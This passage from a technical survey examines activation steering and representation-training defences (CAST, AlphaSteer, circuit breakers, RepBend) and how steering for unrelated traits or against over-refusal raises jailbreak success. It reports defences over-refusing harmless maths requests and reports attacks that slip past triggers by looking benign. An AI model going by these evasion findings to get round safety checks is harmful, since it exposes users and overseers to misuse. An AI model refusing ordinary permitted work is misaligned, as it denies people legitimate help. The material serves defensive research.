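If many directions affect refusal, a vector meant for something else may well overlap with one of them. Li and colleagues tested for this in six open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 3 to 32 billion weights. They made vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy, openness, hallucination and survival instinct, and steered the models with them at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They gave the models 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, either unaltered or with one of two simple fixed attacks.

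Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The effect was usually less than 15 points on plain requests but often exceeded 30 under attack.

The meaning of a trait did not reliably predict how steering toward it would affect attack success. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally made attacks more successful, which fits the idea that an agreeable model complies more. But steering toward opposition to LGBTQ rights or cooperation with other AI systems made them less successful. The vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights also made the model refuse more harmless requests, so attacks succeeded less often because the model refused more in general rather than because its judgement improved.

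Cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted attack success much better. Vectors that pointed partly against refusal raised attack success, and vectors that pointed partly along it lowered attack success. Under one of the attacks, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation between traits in five of the six models. It explained almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B, though the relationship appeared there under the other attack and on plain requests. Each percentage comes from only nine vectors, but the pattern recurred across models.

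Li and colleagues then tested whether the overlap causes the harm by subtracting each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. In the five larger models, this typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15–25%. For Qwen 14B under one attack, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. The overlap with this one direction predicts the harm well but accounts directly for only a small part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that the vector may still overlap with other refusal directions, or that later layers may recreate the removed component.

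Standard capability tests would not have revealed the problem. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, changed little for most models. The two exceptions both had 7 billion parameters. Llama lost up to 8.5 points, and Qwen gained up to 12.3.

### Steering against over-refusal

A developer might steer a model against refusal to reduce needless refusals, and would presumably check that it still declines harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined whether that check is enough, using five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Four of the methods add a vector: a difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, or a vector trained in one of two ways to make good answers more likely. The fifth computes one direction for needless refusals and another for justified ones, removes part of their overlap from the first, and ablates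 what remains.

Goyal and Daumé also took two precautions that many developers would skip. They included harmful requests paired with refusals in the training examples for the four additive methods, and they chose the strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones on validation data.

The steering worked by ordinary standards. Compliance with harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 4 to 32 points on the main test. Most changes in fluency, MMLU and school mathematics scores were not statistically significant. The models still handled most plain harmful requests safely, and their score on this measure fell by at most 10 points.

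Goyal and Daumé then combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreak prompts, making 2,500 test cases. The share that the model handled safely fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. The drop was 19–30 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 5–18 on Qwen2.5-7B, 8–15 on Llama-3.2-3B and 10–16 on Gemma-2-2B. In the worst case, the probe-based vector on Llama-3.1-8B raised compliance on the main over-refusal test from 84% to 94% but reduced safe handling of jailbroken requests from 55% to 25%. Leaving the harmful requests out of the training examples gave similar results, so including them provided little protection against jailbreaks.

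The problem also appeared when Goyal and Daumé steered the same models to rely on a supplied text over their own memory if the two disagreed. The models became better at this and could still answer questions from memory when they had no text. But accuracy fell by 10 to 25 points when the text was related to the question and did not answer it. In both experiments, steering worked on the cases it was designed for but made the models easier to mislead.

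To look for a cause, Goyal and Daumé compared the models' activations on different kinds of requests. Activations for jailbroken requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than activations for plain harmful requests were. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless-looking requests would therefore also make it more willing to answer harmful requests that look harmless. They used a two-dimensional summary of the activations, so the comparison supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

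### First tokens and the safety margin

The vectors in both audits came from data about contested traits or refusals. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vectors from entirely harmless data also weaken safety, using two vectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. A compliance vector came from 100 ordinary instructions, each paired with a willing and an unwilling response opening. A formatting vector came from 400 prompts with and without an instruction to answer in JSON.

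As intended, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% on Gemma, and the formatting vector raised the share of valid JSON by 6 to 13 points across the three models. But both vectors also raised attack success on the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. On Llama-3, the compliance vector reduced refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero but raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. Under an adaptive attack on Llama-2, the success rate rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 88.75% with the formatting vector. Two other adaptive attacks showed the same pattern, but each was tested on only 50 requests, so some of the differences amounted to just two or three answers.

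It is not very surprising that a compliance vector made from refusals weakens refusal. The formatting vector is more interesting, partly because it has a definite endpoint. If u is its direction at length one and z̄ is the average of u·h over prompts that ask for JSON, the edit is

h′ = h + (z̄ − u·h) u

Every state ends up with the value z̄ along u, however far away it started. This is closer to attraction than simple addition is. But the target represents formatted answers, not safe ones, so moving states to it need not improve safety. On Llama-2, attack success on plain harmful requests still rose from 0 to 11.5%.

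Xiong and colleagues traced the harm first to the beginning of the answer. They measured how much steering changes the model's prediction for each token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. If p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that the two models give to token s, it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s))

The divergence was largest over the first few tokens, especially for harmful requests, and then fell quickly. Those tokens usually determine whether an answer begins with an apology or with help. Since the model conditions each new token on what it has already written, a helpful opening makes a helpful continuation more likely. The probability of an answer y to a request x can be split at the first k tokens:

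P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(the rest | x, first k tokens)

Steering can greatly change the first factor, and the second factor then pushes the answer in the same direction. The measurements show where the predictions change most, but they do not prove that the early change alone causes the harm.

The other part of the explanation concerns the hidden states, from which a linear probe could distinguish harmful from harmless requests at almost every layer. Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest that the model refuses roughly when a score w·h is high enough, where h is the hidden state. Steering replaces h with h + a v, where v is the steering vector, which changes the score by a(w·v). If a(w·v) is negative, every request's score moves toward the harmless side by the same amount. A harmful request's safety margin is the gap between its score and the threshold for refusal.

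This would explain why Goyal and Daumé's ordinary checks missed the problem. In the earlier example, with a refusal threshold of 4, a plain harmful request measures 6 and a disguised one 4.5. If steering lowers every state by 1, the model still refuses the plain request, now at 5, but answers the disguised one, now at 3.5. A test with only plain requests would show no change in refusals.

Xiong and colleagues also used t-SNE to project the hidden states onto a two-dimensional map. Compliance steering put 60.8% of harmful requests on the harmless side of a dividing line, and JSON steering put 58.2% there. These percentages are weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances and the paper presents the line only as an illustration.

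As a remedy, they built the compliance vector for Llama-3 from 50 harmless instructions with willing openings and 50 harmful ones with refusals. Attack success on plain harmful requests was then 5%, compared with 36% for the original compliance vector and 4% without steering in the same experiment. Under the adaptive attack, it was 76%, compared with 93% for the original vector and 73% without steering. This is a better result than Goyal and Daumé obtained by adding harmful examples, but it comes from one model and one attack.

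### Learning which part to remove

The audits leave open whether the safety cost is inseparable from the steering effect. In August 2026, Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that most of the cost can be removed. They do not assume that the harmful part of a steering vector v lies along the known refusal direction. They search for a direction q, of length one, whose removal makes the steered model safe:

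v* = v − (q·v) q

They then stretch v* back to the length of v. The edit changes only the steering vector, which the developer adds to the model's activations as usual.

The search for q is a constrained optimisation. It looks for the direction that best preserves refusals of harmful requests, subject to limits on two side effects:

minimise L_safety(q) subject to L_effect(q) ≤ ε and L_refusal(q) ≤ 0

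L_safety is a version of the Kullback–Leibler formula that sums only over tokens typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". It compares the steered model with the unsteered one on harmful requests and falls as the steered model becomes more likely to refuse. L_effect measures how much the model's answers to prompts about the trait differ between the corrected and original vectors. L_refusal measures any increase in refusals of harmless requests.

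Each limit has a Lagrange multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty weight. After each training step, the procedure updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η(L − limit)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty grows while the side effect exceeds its limit and shrinks once it is within it, so the developer does not have to guess a fixed weight. The search takes 90 to 120 minutes on one GPU for each vector.

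Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. They measured attack success on plain requests and under six attacks, three of which were not used in training. The table gives the average attack success rate in percent at a strength of 1, with the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
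|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 (43.5) | 35.0 (63.5) | 33.6 (61.4) | 15.7 (29.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 (20.6) | 26.8 (59.5) | 18.8 (35.9) | 7.5 (20.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 (4.7) | 12.5 (51.2) | 10.8 (51.4) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the known refusal direction helped only slightly on two of the models, much as in the earlier audit. Removing the learned direction made both Qwen models safer on average than without steering, and left Llama within one point of its original rate.

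The corrected vectors kept most of the steering effect. A language-model judge scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, and the corrected vectors produced on average 104.9% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-7B, 87.6% on Qwen2.5-14B and 112.6% on Llama. The weakest result was for positive steering on Qwen2.5-14B, where about 75% remained. On XSTest, the test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, false refusals were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered rate. Scores for knowledge, mathematics and following instructions were a few points higher or lower than with the original vectors.

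The limits on side effects were essential. When Li and Kasneci dropped both limits for the corrigibility vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 points and the model showed less of the trait than it had without steering. Without the limits, the easiest way to make the model safe was to make it refuse nearly everything. Removing more directions did not help much. For the power-seeking vector on Qwen2.5-7B, removing two directions instead of one lowered attack success by another 2 points but cut the steering effect by more than half.

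The harmful part also differs between vectors. The learned directions for the three traits had cosine similarities between 0.24 and 0.84. When Li and Kasneci removed the average of the three from a sycophancy vector on Qwen2.5-7B, the increase in attack success fell from 10.6 to 4.7 points. Removing the direction learned for the sycophancy vector instead brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered rate. A developer would therefore have to repeat the training for each new vector.

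The corrected vector still shifts activations by a fixed amount, wherever they already are, and its safety depends on the strength. Li and Kasneci trained the Llama corrections at strengths of ±0.5 and tested them at up to ±1.5. Averaged over the three traits, no attack's success rate rose more than 5 points above the unsteered model's at any strength. But with the corrected corrigibility vector at a strength of 1.5, one attack's success rate on Llama was still 12.5 points above the unsteered rate, compared with 47.2 points above it with the original vector.

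## Steering only when the input calls for it

Methods developed after fixed steering vectors still push activations along a direction, but the push depends on the input. Some adjust when to act, others adjust how far to move the activation, and a few also adjust where it should end up.

### A trigger in front of the push

The simplest change concerns only when to act. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2025), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, put a trigger in front of an ordinary refusal vector and call the method CAST. Besides the refusal vector v, it needs a condition vector c that picks out a class of prompts, such as harmful ones. The edit is

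h′ = h + f(h) a v,

where a is the strength and f(h) is either 1 or 0, depending on which side of a threshold the similarity between h and c falls. Apart from a small non-linear adjustment, this similarity is |c·h|/(‖c‖‖h‖), the cosine similarity without its sign. A search over training prompts picks the layer, the threshold and the side that should trigger steering. In one model, Hermes 2 Pro, CAST steers when the similarity at layer 7 is below 0.048.

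On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts not used for fitting, steering increased refusals mainly on the harmful ones in all seven models tested. The condition that triggers steering is separate from the steering itself, so a developer can also combine conditions (refuse hate speech or adult content) or reverse one (refuse anything that is not about legal advice).

A threshold that separates one mix of prompts may fail on another. CAST's training data contrasted harmful prompts with everyday instructions, and mathematics problems don't closely resemble either. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen et al., 2025) and *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim et al., 2026), which both propose rival methods, tested CAST on school and competition mathematics. Accuracy fell to 3% or less on every model tested, although some had solved more than 80% of the school problems without steering. *AlphaSteer* reports that on Llama-3.1-8B,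 most of the problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them.

### Making the push vanish on benign activations

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It computes the push from the activation itself, using a matrix Δ:

h′ = h + a Δh

The matrix should make Δh zero for a benign activation and close to the refusal vector r for a harmful one.

The first condition can be written as ΔH = 0, where the columns of the matrix H are the activations of many benign prompts. This means that every row of Δ has a zero dot product with every column of H. The set of all vectors with this property is called the null space of H (strictly, its left null space), so the rows of Δ must lie in it.

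Finding it directly from thousands of columns would be slow, but the smaller square matrix C = HHᵀ has the same null space. For any vector x,

xᵀCx = ‖Hᵀx‖² = Σ (x·hᵢ)²,

where the sum runs over the benign activations. If Cx = 0, the left-hand side is zero, so every x·hᵢ must be zero too. Conversely, if every x·hᵢ is zero, then Cx = 0.

The eigenvectors of C are a set of perpendicular directions, and by the same formula each eigenvalue is the total squared extent of the benign activations along its direction. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that no benign activation uses. Put the eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero, each of length one, into the columns of a matrix U. The projection onto the null space is

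P = UUᵀ.

Multiplying an activation by P keeps only its components along the unused directions, so Ph = 0 for every benign h in the sample. If Δ has the form MP, then Δh = MPh = 0 for those activations for any M. The same holds for any weighted sum of them, so the method can also protect benign prompts outside the sample.

In practice, the push is close to zero but not exactly zero. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, far more than the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama's activations, so there may be no direction along which every prompt's activation is zero. But most of the eigenvalues are tiny, and the method treats the smallest 60% as zero. On benign test prompts for Llama, the directions it protects accounted for 96–99% of the activations' squared length on average, depending on the layer.

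### Fitting refusal with the freedom that remains

M is still free, and AlphaSteer uses it to meet the second condition. Let the columns of H_m be the activations of harmful prompts, and let R contain one copy of r for each. The method chooses M to minimise

‖MPH_m − R‖² + β‖MP‖².

The first term measures how far the pushes are from r. The second, with weight β, discourages large entries in M, which would fit the training prompts too closely. This is ordinary regularised linear regression, so an exact formula gives the best M without gradient training. The whole fit took 90 seconds on Llama, compared with 20 minutes for training the model to refuse the same prompts.

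Every column of R is the same vector, which makes the result simpler than the matrix suggests. The solution reduces to

Δh = (w·h) r, with w = (PH_mH_mᵀP + βP)⁺ PH_m1,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse (an inverse that ignores directions in which the matrix is zero) and 1 is a column of ones. So at each layer AlphaSteer adds the familiar refusal vector with a strength proportional to w·h, a linear readout. The regression makes this readout as close as it can to 1 on harmful prompts, while the projection keeps it near 0 on benign ones. AlphaSteer therefore changes how far each activation moves and, in effect, when to act. It does not define a place where the activation should stop.

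A model whose activations have three numbers shows the arithmetic. Suppose the benign sample is (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Then

C = [5 5 0; 5 10 0; 0 0 0],

with rows separated by semicolons. Its only eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (0, 0, 1), so P keeps the third coordinate and removes the other two. Let the harmful sample be (2, 2, 2) and (1, 3, 2), with r = (4, 0, 0) and β = 0. The readout must equal 1 when the third coordinate is 2, which gives w = (0, 0, 0.5). With a = 1, the edits are as follows.

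| Input | Before | w·h | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, similar to the sample | (3, 4, 0) | 0 | (3, 4, 0) |
| Harmful, from the sample | (1, 3, 2) | 1 | (5, 3, 2) |
| Harmful, partly disguised | (1, 3, 0.5) | 0.25 | (2, 3, 0.5) |
| Harmful, fully disguised | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | (2, 2, 0) |
| Benign, of an unfamiliar kind | (2, 1, 1) | 0.5 | (4, 1, 1) |

The last two rows show the possible errors, which are harmful requests that stay within the directions benign prompts use and benign requests that fall outside them.

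### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues tested the method on three models with seven attacks, applying each attack to 100 harmful questions. None of these attacks or questions appeared in the training data. The table gives the average attack success rate and then a utility score, both as percentages. The utility score averages the compliance rate on the safe questions in XSTest, scores on two mathematics tests, and the result of an answer-quality comparison in which the unsteered model scores 50 by definition.

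| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 52 / 67 | 79 / 78 | 75 / 64 |
| Refusal vector on every input | 0 / 29 | 0 / 20 | 1 / 2 |
| CAST | 19 / 30 | 33 / 30 | 27 / 25 |
| AlphaSteer | 8 / 67 | 3 / 76 | 2 / 62 |

The refusal vector alone stops nearly every attack but severely reduces the model's utility. AlphaSteer gives up a little of that protection and keeps nearly all of the utility. It also did better on both measures than Surgical and Jailbreak Antidote, which refine the refusal vector but still apply it to every prompt. But on Llama, 37% of the attacks that hide the request in a cipher still succeeded, a weakness that the averages obscure.

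The result depends on how many directions the method treats as unused by benign prompts. When this share was 10% in Llama instead of 60%, average attack success was 18% and utility was unchanged. At 99%, attack success fell to 1%, but utility dropped from 67 to 42. The size of the benign sample also matters. With 3,000 benign prompts instead of 14,000, utility fell to 53 because more of the test prompts used directions that the method treated as unused. The sample does not have to cover every kind of prompt, though. Removing all the mathematics problems from it lowered the score on either mathematics test by at most 4 points.

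The strength a also has to be right. Sheng and colleagues used 0.5 on Llama. At 0.4, three variants of another attack, which scrambles the request's text, still succeeded at least 85% of the time, compared with at most 16% at 0.5. A developer who had tuned the strength on easier attacks could have chosen a value that was too low.

### Setting the distance by position

AlphaSteer pushes harder when an input looks more harmful. In *AdaSteer*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) also account for how far the input is from being refused. They found that the attacks that moved a request farthest from refusal were the hardest to defend against and needed the strongest push.

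AdaSteer therefore measures two positions. The rejection direction runs from harmful requests that the model answers to harmful requests that it refuses. The harmfulness direction compares harmful and benign requests, all of which the model answers, so that the difference reflects harm and not refusal. If x_r and x_c are an activation's positions along the two directions, the edit is

h′ = h + (w_r x_r + b_r) v_r + (w_c x_c + b_c) v_c,

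where v_r points toward refusal and v_c toward compliance. The constants come from recording how much steering different training requests needed. A request far from refusal gets a larger push toward it, and a request that looks benign gets a larger push toward compliance. The second push is necessary because benign requests can also lie far from refusal. As v_c is the part of the harmfulness direction that lies along the rejection direction, both pushes act on the same line. The change concerns how far to move, and there is no off switch.

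Across seven attacks, AdaSteer reduced average attack success from 59% to 8% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 70% to 14% on Gemma-2-9B, with little loss of answer quality. But when Kwon and colleagues retested it on Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on school mathematics fell from 83% to 7%, and the model refused only 71% of the plain harmful requests in JailbreakBench, down from 95% without steering. AdaSteer may have lost these refusals by mistakenly steering the model toward compliance. Neither problem appeared in their tests on Llama-3.1-8B, so the fitted constants seem to transfer unevenly.

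A rule from 2026 takes the distance from the geometry of the activations instead of fitting it. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, wanted to use a refusal direction computed from text in models that also accept images and video. They found that images as such push activations toward refusal, harmful or not. Their method, MARS, first subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images. Let h_c be the result and r̂ the refusal direction at length one. If r̂·h_c is zero or less, MARS does nothing. Otherwise it moves the activation along r̂ by

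d = min(‖h_c − μ_accept‖, ‖h_c − μ_refuse‖),

the distance to the nearer of two class centres, the average activations for accepted and refused text prompts. The idea is that a step no longer than this should stay in a region that the data cover. MARS thus changes both when to act and how far to move. On the line between the centres, the step is longest halfway and shrinks toward either end, so a harmful input close to the accepted group gets little correction.

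MARS raised refusal rates for harmful images in all five models tested, for example from 14% to 79% in Qwen3-VL and from 18% to 43% in Gemma 3. The models refused between 1% and 10% of safe images. Accuracy on a test of university-level questions with images stayed about the same in four models but fell from 51% to 38% in Qwen3.5. AdaSteer, which D'Incà and colleagues ran for comparison, raised refusals of harmful images by less than 5 points in every model.

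### Correcting one token at a time

A conversation can go wrong after a good start, so a single decision at the prompt may not be enough. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, check every token. They steer for honesty and compassion, not refusal, but the geometry would be the same. A linear classifier supplies a direction v̂ of length one and a threshold m. For each token, the method computes the reading ρ = v̂·h and leaves the activation alone if ρ is at least m. Otherwise it applies one of two rules:

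- Steer to target: h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂, which sets the reading to a chosen value s among the honest examples.
- Steer to mirror: h′ = h + 2a(m − ρ)v̂, which at a = 1 reflects the reading to the other side of the threshold.

With m = 4, s = 6 and a = 1, the two rules give these readings.

| Reading before | Steer to target | Steer to mirror |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3.5 | 6 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

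The mirror rule's correction shrinks to zero as the reading approaches the threshold, while the target rule's correction jumps there. Both rules determine when to edit an activation, how far to move it and where it ends up. They also count as attraction, because the acceptable states form a half-space and the edit moves stray activations into it. Unlike projection onto the nearest acceptable point, which stops at the boundary, they usually move activations past it.

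Herbster and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts that told it to deceive or dismiss users, then ran conversations of five turns for honesty and ten for compassion. Both rules restored the desired trait, as did a fixed vector. But the fixed vector caused the most repetition, and in the compassion test it made the model's answers less coherent over the ten turns. The mirror rule caused the least repetition and best preserved general abilities. The target rule reduced those abilities when steering Llama toward honesty, because the threshold lay between the readings for honest and dishonest text, and many neutral tokens had readings near or below it.

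### Steering toward a safe alternative

All the refusal methods so far aim at the same outcome, which is often a one-line refusal. ALTSTEER, the method of Kwon and colleagues, changes where the answer should end up. It first computes the cosine similarity between the prompt's activation and the refusal vector at every layer, and steers only if the average is positive. It then adds two vectors, whose strengths change as the answer grows:

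h′ = h + a_r(1 − √(i/T)) v_ref + a_s(1 + √(i/T)) v_alt

Here i is the number of the current token and T is the maximum length, 512 tokens. The vector v_alt is the average difference between refusals that include both an explanation and a safe suggestion and refusals that include neither, minus its component along v_ref. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strengths start at 1.5 for refusal and 1 for the alternative, and reach 0.75 and 1.5 by token 128. The answer should therefore open with a refusal and continue with something useful. The method steers toward a kind of answer, but it doesn't define a safe set or a point at which to stop.

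On four sets of harmful requests, ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's answers that offered a safe alternative from 22% to 61%, and mathematics scores barely changed. But longer answers also had more room for harmful information. Among answers with an alternative, the share that contained such information rose from 9% to 18%. Because three times as many answers now offered an alternative, those that also contained harmful information rose from about 2% of all answers to 13%. Qwen2.5-7B already offered safe alternatives 84% of the time, and ALTSTEER did not improve on that.

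### Harmful inputs that look benign

A method that leaves benign inputs unsteered also leaves a harmful input unsteered if it mistakes it for a benign one. This happens in CAST when the similarity falls on the wrong side of the threshold, in AlphaSteer when w·h is close to zero, and in MARS when the projection is negative. The model then answers as it would without the defence, however strong the push would have been. AdaSteer can do worse, because it pushes the model toward compliance when a harmful request looks benign.

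Kwon and colleagues tested their own trigger on plain harmful requests, not jailbreaks. It caught 76.5% of them on Llama and 80.6% on Qwen, so roughly a fifth to a quarter got no correction. A version that used only Llama's last layer caught 88.8%, but by their precision figures it would also have raised the false alarm rate on harmless inputs from about 2% to 9%. They preferred the version with fewer false alarms because most requests in ordinary use are harmless.

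ALTSTEER's trigger measures whether an activation already points toward refusal, so it tends to miss the requests that the model was going to answer. This fits the finding that Llama refused no more harmful requests with ALTSTEER than without it on any of the four sets. The method mainly improved refusals that would have happened anyway. A trigger based on harmfulness avoids this problem but has trouble with disguised requests. Goyal and Daumé found that the activations of these requests lie much closer to those of harmless requests. In a comparison by Kwon and colleagues, a harmfulness-based trigger left many harmful prompts uncorrected.

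An adaptive attacker could search for such misses. AlphaSteer has been tested against one adaptive attack, which had full access to the steering method and optimised its prompts for 200 steps. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack succeeded 4.5% of the time against AlphaSteer, compared with 20.5% against a fixed refusal vector and 42.5% against the unsteered model. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to the more complex geometry an attacker faces when the push depends on the input. The result is encouraging, but it covers one attack on one model, and the attack sought a harmful answer without specifically trying to bring w·h to zero. An attack with both aims would be a harder test of the readout the defence depends on.

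## Training a model to move its harmful representations

Steering a model requires editing its activations every time it runs. A developer can instead train the model to compute different activations on harmful text by itself. The push or pull then becomes part of the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. Papers on these methods usually call activations representations.

Most of the losses below compare the activations of two copies of a model on the same text. One copy is frozen, and the other is trained through LoRA adapters, small matrices that modify the original weights. Let u be the frozen copy's activation on a harmful text and b its activation on a benign one. The trained copy's activations on the same texts are u′ and b′.

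### Circuit breakers

Zou, Phan and colleagues argued in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that refusal training leaves a model's harmful states intact, so any prompt that gets past the refusal can still reach them. Their method, circuit breaking, tries to make those states unusable however the model reaches them.

Training needs two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests and answers written by a model without safety training. The retain set contains ordinary conversations and questions from XSTest, the over-refusal test. Llama-3 already refuses most harmful requests, which makes its harmful states hard to reach. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from the circuit breaker set, so that the model would process harmful text without first entering a refusal state. They also added examples of refusals to Llama-3's retain set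 to preserve its existing refusals.

At each training step, both copies read a batch from each set, and the procedure computes two losses from their activations at layers 10 and 20:

L_reroute = max(0, cos(u, u′))

L_retain = ‖b − b′‖

Here cos is the cosine similarity. Training starts with u′ equal to u, so the rerouting loss starts at 1. It falls to zero when u′ is at right angles to u, and the maximum stops the push there. The retain loss is the distance that a benign activation has moved. At step t of T, the total is

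L = α(1 − t/2T) L_reroute + α(t/2T) L_retain.

Training starts with all the weight on the rerouting loss and ends with the two losses weighted equally. It takes 150 steps, about 20 minutes on one GPU.

In the original tests, the average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3-8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral-7B. These averages cover ten settings, including one with no attack. Scores for conversation and general knowledge fell by less than 1%, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral. Later evaluations found the early robustness claims too optimistic, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024) had challenged them within weeks. The method is still a common baseline, and Tran and colleagues retrained it in 2026 to compare it with their barriers.

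Some tests also made the side effects look smaller than they were. The retain set included XSTest, so a good XSTest score is weak evidence of how the model handles other harmless prompts. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, found that the published Llama-3 model matched the original on XSTest but complied with only 52% of another set of harmless prompts that resemble attacks, compared with 92% for the original.

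On Llama-3, leaving the examples that bypass refusal out of the training data raised the average success rate of six attacks from 2.5% to 5.8%. Leaving refusals out of the retain set instead lowered it to 0.6% but made the model less capable. Zou and colleagues also used the same data to train a probe that stops the model as soon as any token looks harmful. At a similar refusal rate, their better probe cut average attack success on Llama-3 from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for circuit breakers. None of the attacks was designed to evade the probe, which favours it somewhat, but the result suggests that much of the benefit comes from checking the model's state throughout the answer.

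### A push without a destination

Circuit breakers are a repulsive method under the definition used for steering, because the rerouting loss only requires the new activation, u′, to differ from the old one, u. The loss does have a stopping point, which makes it a little like attraction. It is zero whenever the dot product of u′ and u is zero or negative, which is true of half of all possible activations. These include activations that lead to refusals or nonsense, and perhaps some that lead to other harmful answers. Each harmful text also has its own u, so two similar requests can end up in quite different places.

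The loss also ignores the length of the activation. If u is (3, 4), then (−4, 3) and (−400, 300) both have a rerouting loss of zero. Zou and colleagues did not control lengths during training, and they observed that activations often became much longer once the circuit breaker had taken effect. This may be because the gradient of cos(u, u′) with respect to u′ is always perpendicular to u′, and a perpendicular step of length s lengthens the activation from ‖u′‖ to √(‖u′‖² + s²). But training changes weights instead of moving u′ directly, so this does not establish the cause.

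Later layers have to process these unusual states. The model often begins a harmful answer and then switches to meaningless text. This protects against misuse, but a harmless request mistakenly treated as harmful can also produce gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

Pulling harmful activations toward an arbitrary target does not solve the problem. When Zou and colleagues used a fixed random vector as the target, training failed to converge on Llama-3. Using a new random vector with all positive entries at each step worked, but average attack success was 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the rerouting loss. On Mistral, the fixed vector reduced attack success to 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the rerouting loss, but lowered the conversation score from 7.5 to 7.1 out of 10. They suggested using a refusal direction as the target and left it to future work.

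### RepBend

Yousefpour and colleagues replaced the angle with a distance and added a partial pull. Their method, RepBend, minimises

L = ½‖b′ − b‖ − α‖u′ − u‖ − βS + γ KL,

with α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and γ = 0.3. The first term keeps benign activations in place. The second rewards harmful ones for moving away from their old positions. S is the average cosine similarity between pairs of the trained copy's activations on harmful requests, so it draws these activations toward a common direction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two copies' predictions on harmless text.

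The examples used to compute S pair requests with either harmful answers or refusals. The first term also keeps the refusal activations near their original positions, so S can pull harmful activations toward the directions of the refusals, though it doesn't affect their length. When Yousefpour and colleagues removed this pull on Llama-3 by setting β to zero, safety became much worse, while all the larger values they tried worked about equally well.

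The loss keeps falling as u′ moves farther from u, so a developer has to stop the training at the right point, which was after 450 steps for Llama-3 and 300 for Mistral. In the paper's tests on Llama-3, the average success rate of eight attacks fell from 34.0% to 3.1%, compared with 8.6% for circuit breakers retrained on similar data. The average capability score fell from 67.1 to 65.9. Llama-3 gave garbled answers to 3 of 320 harmful requests. Mistral gave them more often, and may have needed a stronger push because it was less safe to begin with.

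Simko, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, found that RepBend's published Llama-3 model scored 49% on school mathematics, down from 75%. RepBend's own paper reports a fall of only 1.5 points. Their examples include harmless problems about insects in a garden and animals on a hunt, where the model began the calculation and then repeated nonsense syllables. The published Mistral model showed no such loss. Different test set-ups may explain part of the disagreement, but the examples show the defence interrupting harmless work.

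### The triplet loss

Simko and colleagues give the harmful activations somewhere to go. They borrow the triplet loss, which researchers developed for recognising faces. It compares an item a with a positive example p, which should be close to it, and a negative example n, which should be far away:

L = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is a distance and m is a margin. The loss is zero when a is closer to p than to n by at least m.

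Their defence uses this formula twice. Let c be the average of the trained copy's harmful activations u′ in the current batch. The losses for one harmful text and one benign text are

L_harmful = max(0, d(u′, c) − d(u′, u) + m_h)

L_benign = max(0, d(b′, b) − d(b′, c) + m_b).

The harmful loss pulls u′ toward the common centre c and pushes it from its old position u. The benign loss pulls b′ toward its old position b and pushes it from c. The full loss averages each over the batch and adds the Kullback–Leibler term on benign text:

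L = 0.5 L_benign + 0.4 L_harmful + 0.9 KL.

Suppose each activation has two numbers and d is ordinary distance. The old position is u = (4, 0), the centre is c = (0, 6), which stays fixed for simplicity, and m_h = 4. If the trained copy moves the activation to u′ = (4, 3), its distance from the centre is √(4² + 3²) = 5 and its distance from the old position is 3, so the harmful loss is 5 − 3 + 4 = 6. The table compares this loss with the rerouting loss of circuit breakers and with RepBend's push term, −0.5‖u′ − u‖, for several positions of u′. Lower values are better in every column.

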